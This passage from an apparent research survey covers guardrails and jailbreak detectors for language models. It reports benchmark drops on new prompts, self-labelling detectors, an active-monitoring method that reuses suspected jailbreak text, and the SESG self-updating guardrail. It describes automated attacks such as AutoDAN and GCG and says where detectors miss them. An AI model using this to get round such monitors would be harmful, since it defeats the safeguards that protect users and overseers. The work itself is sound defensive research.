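Qwen3Guard became worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of those in the public set and only about a third of those in the new set. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its decline comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young recommends judging guardrails by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

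Young suggests that some guardrails may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove this. The new prompts may also be harder because Young chose framings that seemed likely to succeed, and because an honest user might send some of the same requests, such as asking how to protect against social engineering. When a guardrail allows a prompt like that, it may be applying a different definition of an attack from the study's rather than missing one.

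As with images, the choice of held-out attacks can determine the result. Suppose a detector relies on one clue that appears in 95% of attacks of types A, B and C but only 10% of type D. Trained on the other three types each time, it would catch 95% of A but only 10% of D, so the same training method would look excellent in one study and nearly useless in another. Hawkins and colleagues and Nayan and colleagues held out attacks that were similar to some in the training data, while Young wrote prompts that avoid the usual signs of an attack.

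### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Attacks change gradually as people share successful prompts and developers block them. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

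They then tried updating the detector every week. In one version, it trained on the correct label for every new prompt, which would require a great deal of human work. In the other, it labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on its own answers, with no human labels after the first month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at two fixed false positive rates:

| Updating method | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
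|---|---|---|
| None after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Training on the detector's own labels worked as well as training on the correct ones because attacks changed slowly. Most new jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones for the current detector to recognise them, and training on them helped it recognise the next slightly different attacks.

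Weekly self-labelling needs a well-trained detector to start from. When the researchers trained the first version on one week of data instead of a month, weekly self-labelling caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The unchanged detector caught 98.0%, so training on its own mistakes had made it slightly worse. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers saved computation by retraining only on the half of the data with the least confident predictions, even when the first version was trained on a full month of data.

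The dataset may make jailbreaks seem to change more gradually than they do. About three quarters of its jailbreaks combine one of 76 published templates with a harmful request. The researchers sampled these templates for each day according to votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, so the same template can appear in many weeks. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

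To test the effect of a sudden change in attacks, Piet and colleagues used two automated attacks absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Both search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a language model comply. The self-updating detector caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts. A detector that misses most examples of a new attack labels them harmless, and training on those labels would reinforce the error.

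The researchers therefore designed a second detector, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. If the language model gives a harmful answer, another model separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request.
2. The monitor attaches the same jailbreak text to ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
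3. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. It can act only after the language model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them on first use.

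The two detectors make different mistakes. Active monitoring caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the self-updating detector missed. When an alarm from either one counted as a detection, the two together caught 99.9% of all jailbreaks in the main dataset, with 1.1% false positives. Here the benefit came from combining two different detection methods, without a gate or specialists in particular attack types.

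### A guardrail that updates itself in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe SESG, a system that updates a commercial guardrail at the security company Sangfor. SESG searches for new attacks directly, so it does not depend on the current guardrail to label them correctly. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, research papers, online forums and their own tests. The system also looks for large groups of prompts that differ in meaning from the training data, which may reveal a new category of harm. A person must confirm each threat before the system responds to it.

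SESG then uses larger language models to write about 4,000 training examples. For a new jailbreak technique, the models infer rewriting rules from at least 30 examples and apply them to both harmful and harmless requests, so the guardrail learns that an unusual style is not harmful in itself. For a new category of harm, such as help with gambling, the models write both harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject.

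Before training, SESG checks the examples and selects more of the kind that the current guardrail gets wrong, such as harmless prompts in a new style that it tends to block. A "routing agent" then examines the retrained model and chooses what to do next, but it does not assign prompts to experts. The guardrail remains a single generalist model with 1.7 billion parameters, so SESG updates the whole model where BAGEL would add a specialist. Neither study compares these two ways of updating.

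Over six rounds, SESG adapted to each new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Ming and colleagues report that the updated guardrail outperformed static guardrails of up to 9 billion parameters on the six new threats and kept its general ability to screen prompts. In two months of use, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

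The guardrail trained on examples of each threat before the test, so these results measure how quickly a detector can recover. They do not show how many attacks it would have stopped before seeing those examples. Attackers can still exploit a weakness while staff notice the attack and collect 30 examples, and during the 16 to 24 hours of updating that follow.
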